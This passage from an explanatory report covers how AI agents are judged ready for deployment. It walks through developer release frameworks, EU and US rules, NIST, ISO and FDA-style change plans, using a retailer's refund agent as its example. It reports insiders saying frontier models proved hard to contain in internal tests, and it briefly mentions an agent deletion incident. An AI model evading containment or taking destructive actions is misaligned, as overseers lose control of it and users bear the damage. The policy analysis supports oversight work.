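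A gap in public documents doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Some vendors may share test results privately with customers, and a retailer could require them in its contract.

### How leading developers decide to release a model

The largest developers publish frameworks that link a model's release to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework works roughly as follows:

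1. Staff test whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A "high" ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" one could open up new routes.
3. A high rating requires safeguards before release. A critical rating requires them during development too.
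4. An internal safety group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

The company usually publishes a system card with the model.

The critical risk rating of OpenAI's Astra model led to limits on who could use which abilities, but it did not stop the release. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September, the company announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would have access to the strongest cyber abilities at first.

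According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it described there.

In both cases, the company that built the model also judged whether its safeguards were good enough. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a financial reason to keep releasing models and a reason to avoid a public disaster.

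### Staff doubts about the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

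An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share these doubts. The report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

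Rules that apply only at release miss models that a company already uses for its own work, which are in production even if the company never releases them. In August, Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, though Claude is not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured.

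### Approving a model and approving a product

A developer's decision to release a model doesn't settle whether a product built on it is ready.

| | The model developer | The retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe misuse or loss of control | Wrong payments and leaked customer data |
| What it can test | The model, under many possible uses | The model with the retailer's prompt, tools, rules and data |
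| What it can't see | Most customers' tools and permissions | How the vendor trained the model, and most of its internal tests |
| When to decide again | A new model, or new evidence of danger | Any change to the model, prompt, tools, rules or job |

A system card might show that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, but not whether it will confuse two orders from the same customer. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see the other's part.

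*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that developers should build the means for agents to pause and ask for approval, and that the companies deploying them should choose how much oversight each action needs. Either can relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. For the retailer, that could mean checking the agent's payments for several months before raising the $100 limit.

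### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. For these systems, the Act's requirements resemble the demands of production readiness:

- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using it must keep the logs for at least six months.
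- **Human oversight:** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.
- **Robustness:** The system must be suitably accurate, secure and resistant to errors. The provider has to state its accuracy, but the Act sets no general minimum.
- **Monitoring:** The provider must collect and analyse data on performance after release.
- **Incident reports:** The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

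These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

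The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. If the retailer also used it to decide which customers could buy on credit, that use probably would, even with the same model and harness.

Lighter rules already apply to ordinary agents. Since August 2026, providers have had to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial. Lewis Silkin explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Many products may have needed changes, because Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented default of telling people they were dealing with AI.

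The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but these duties do not apply to a retailer that only uses such a model.

### What American rules require

The main state laws on AI safety apply to companies that develop the most powerful models.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | When it applies |
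|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
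| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form safety teams, hire external auditors and set standards for internal controls | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

California defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its law focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The PocketOS deletion hurt nobody and caused far smaller losses, so it would almost certainly not have been a reportable incident, and neither would a day of mistaken refunds.

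SB 53 requires large developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This partly closes the gap left by rules that begin at release, although the companies write the assessments themselves.

The White House accord of September 2026 originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, a company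 could meet the December deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

### Standards from NIST, ISO and older industries

Companies outside these laws can follow voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises companies to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and to have a way to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. It sets no pass mark, so two companies could follow it and accept very different error rates.

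ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, internal audits and improvements. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard. Certification shows that the company has a process for deciding whether its agents are ready, but not that any particular agent is ready.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), addressed to NIST, argues that existing NIST frameworks don't fully cover agents that cause harm simply by being unreliable. It recommends that companies set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent goes into production, and retest it regularly. The minimums would depend on the job, so a customer-service agent that handles money would need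 higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant.

Older industries can serve as models. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, sets the permitted chance of failure according to how much harm a failure could do. For a safety function that operates only when needed, the third of its four levels permits a failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n bound, an agent would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

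Such standards may not transfer easily to agents, which lack the fixed operating conditions on which traditional reliability engineering relies. But setting an acceptable failure rate before testing would still help, because it stops a team from deciding afterwards that whatever rate it measured is good enough.

### Planned changes to medical AI

Medical regulators have long had to deal with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised devices that use AI since the 1990s. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a significant change, which would be slow for software that benefits from frequent retraining. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts:

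- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks

For example, a company that makes software for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum share of cancers the new version must detect. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another FDA review. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to diagnose a different disease, would usually need a new submission.

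Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider planned and documented those changes in the original assessment.

The retailer could write a plan like this for replacing its model. The plan might require a test on 3,000 fresh requests, a maximum number of wrong payments, a two-day canary release and a way to return to the old model. But the FDA's method has two advantages the retailer would lack. An outside regulator reviews the plan before anyone knows the test results, and the manufacturer usually controls when its software changes. A retailer whose vendor updates a model without notice can't test the new version first, so the contract should require the vendor to keep model versions fixed or announce changes in advance.

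### What does compliance prove?

Legal compliance is limited evidence that a system works. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and no outside body checks the product before release. The requirements for accuracy and robustness also leave room for judgement. A compliant provider has documented its tests and declared the results adequate, but another expert might disagree.

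The American state laws provide even less information about a specific product. A developer can comply with SB 53 while its model handles refunds badly, because the law concerns catastrophic harm. Illinois will require an independent audit, but the value of such an audit to a customer depends on what the auditor examines. Checking whether a company followed its own safety framework doesn't measure how often its agent pays the wrong person.

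The requirements are still useful. Automatic logs give investigators evidence, and deadlines for incident reports make it harder for a company to hide a serious failure. Regulators and the public can hold a developer to the framework it published. These benefits come mostly after release, when someone uses the records to find a problem.

The lack of a specific AI law doesn't free the retailer from responsibility either. The Princeton response cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer. This was a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, so the response goes too far in treating it as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' output. But a retailer would be unwise to assume it could blame its agent for a refund promised in error.
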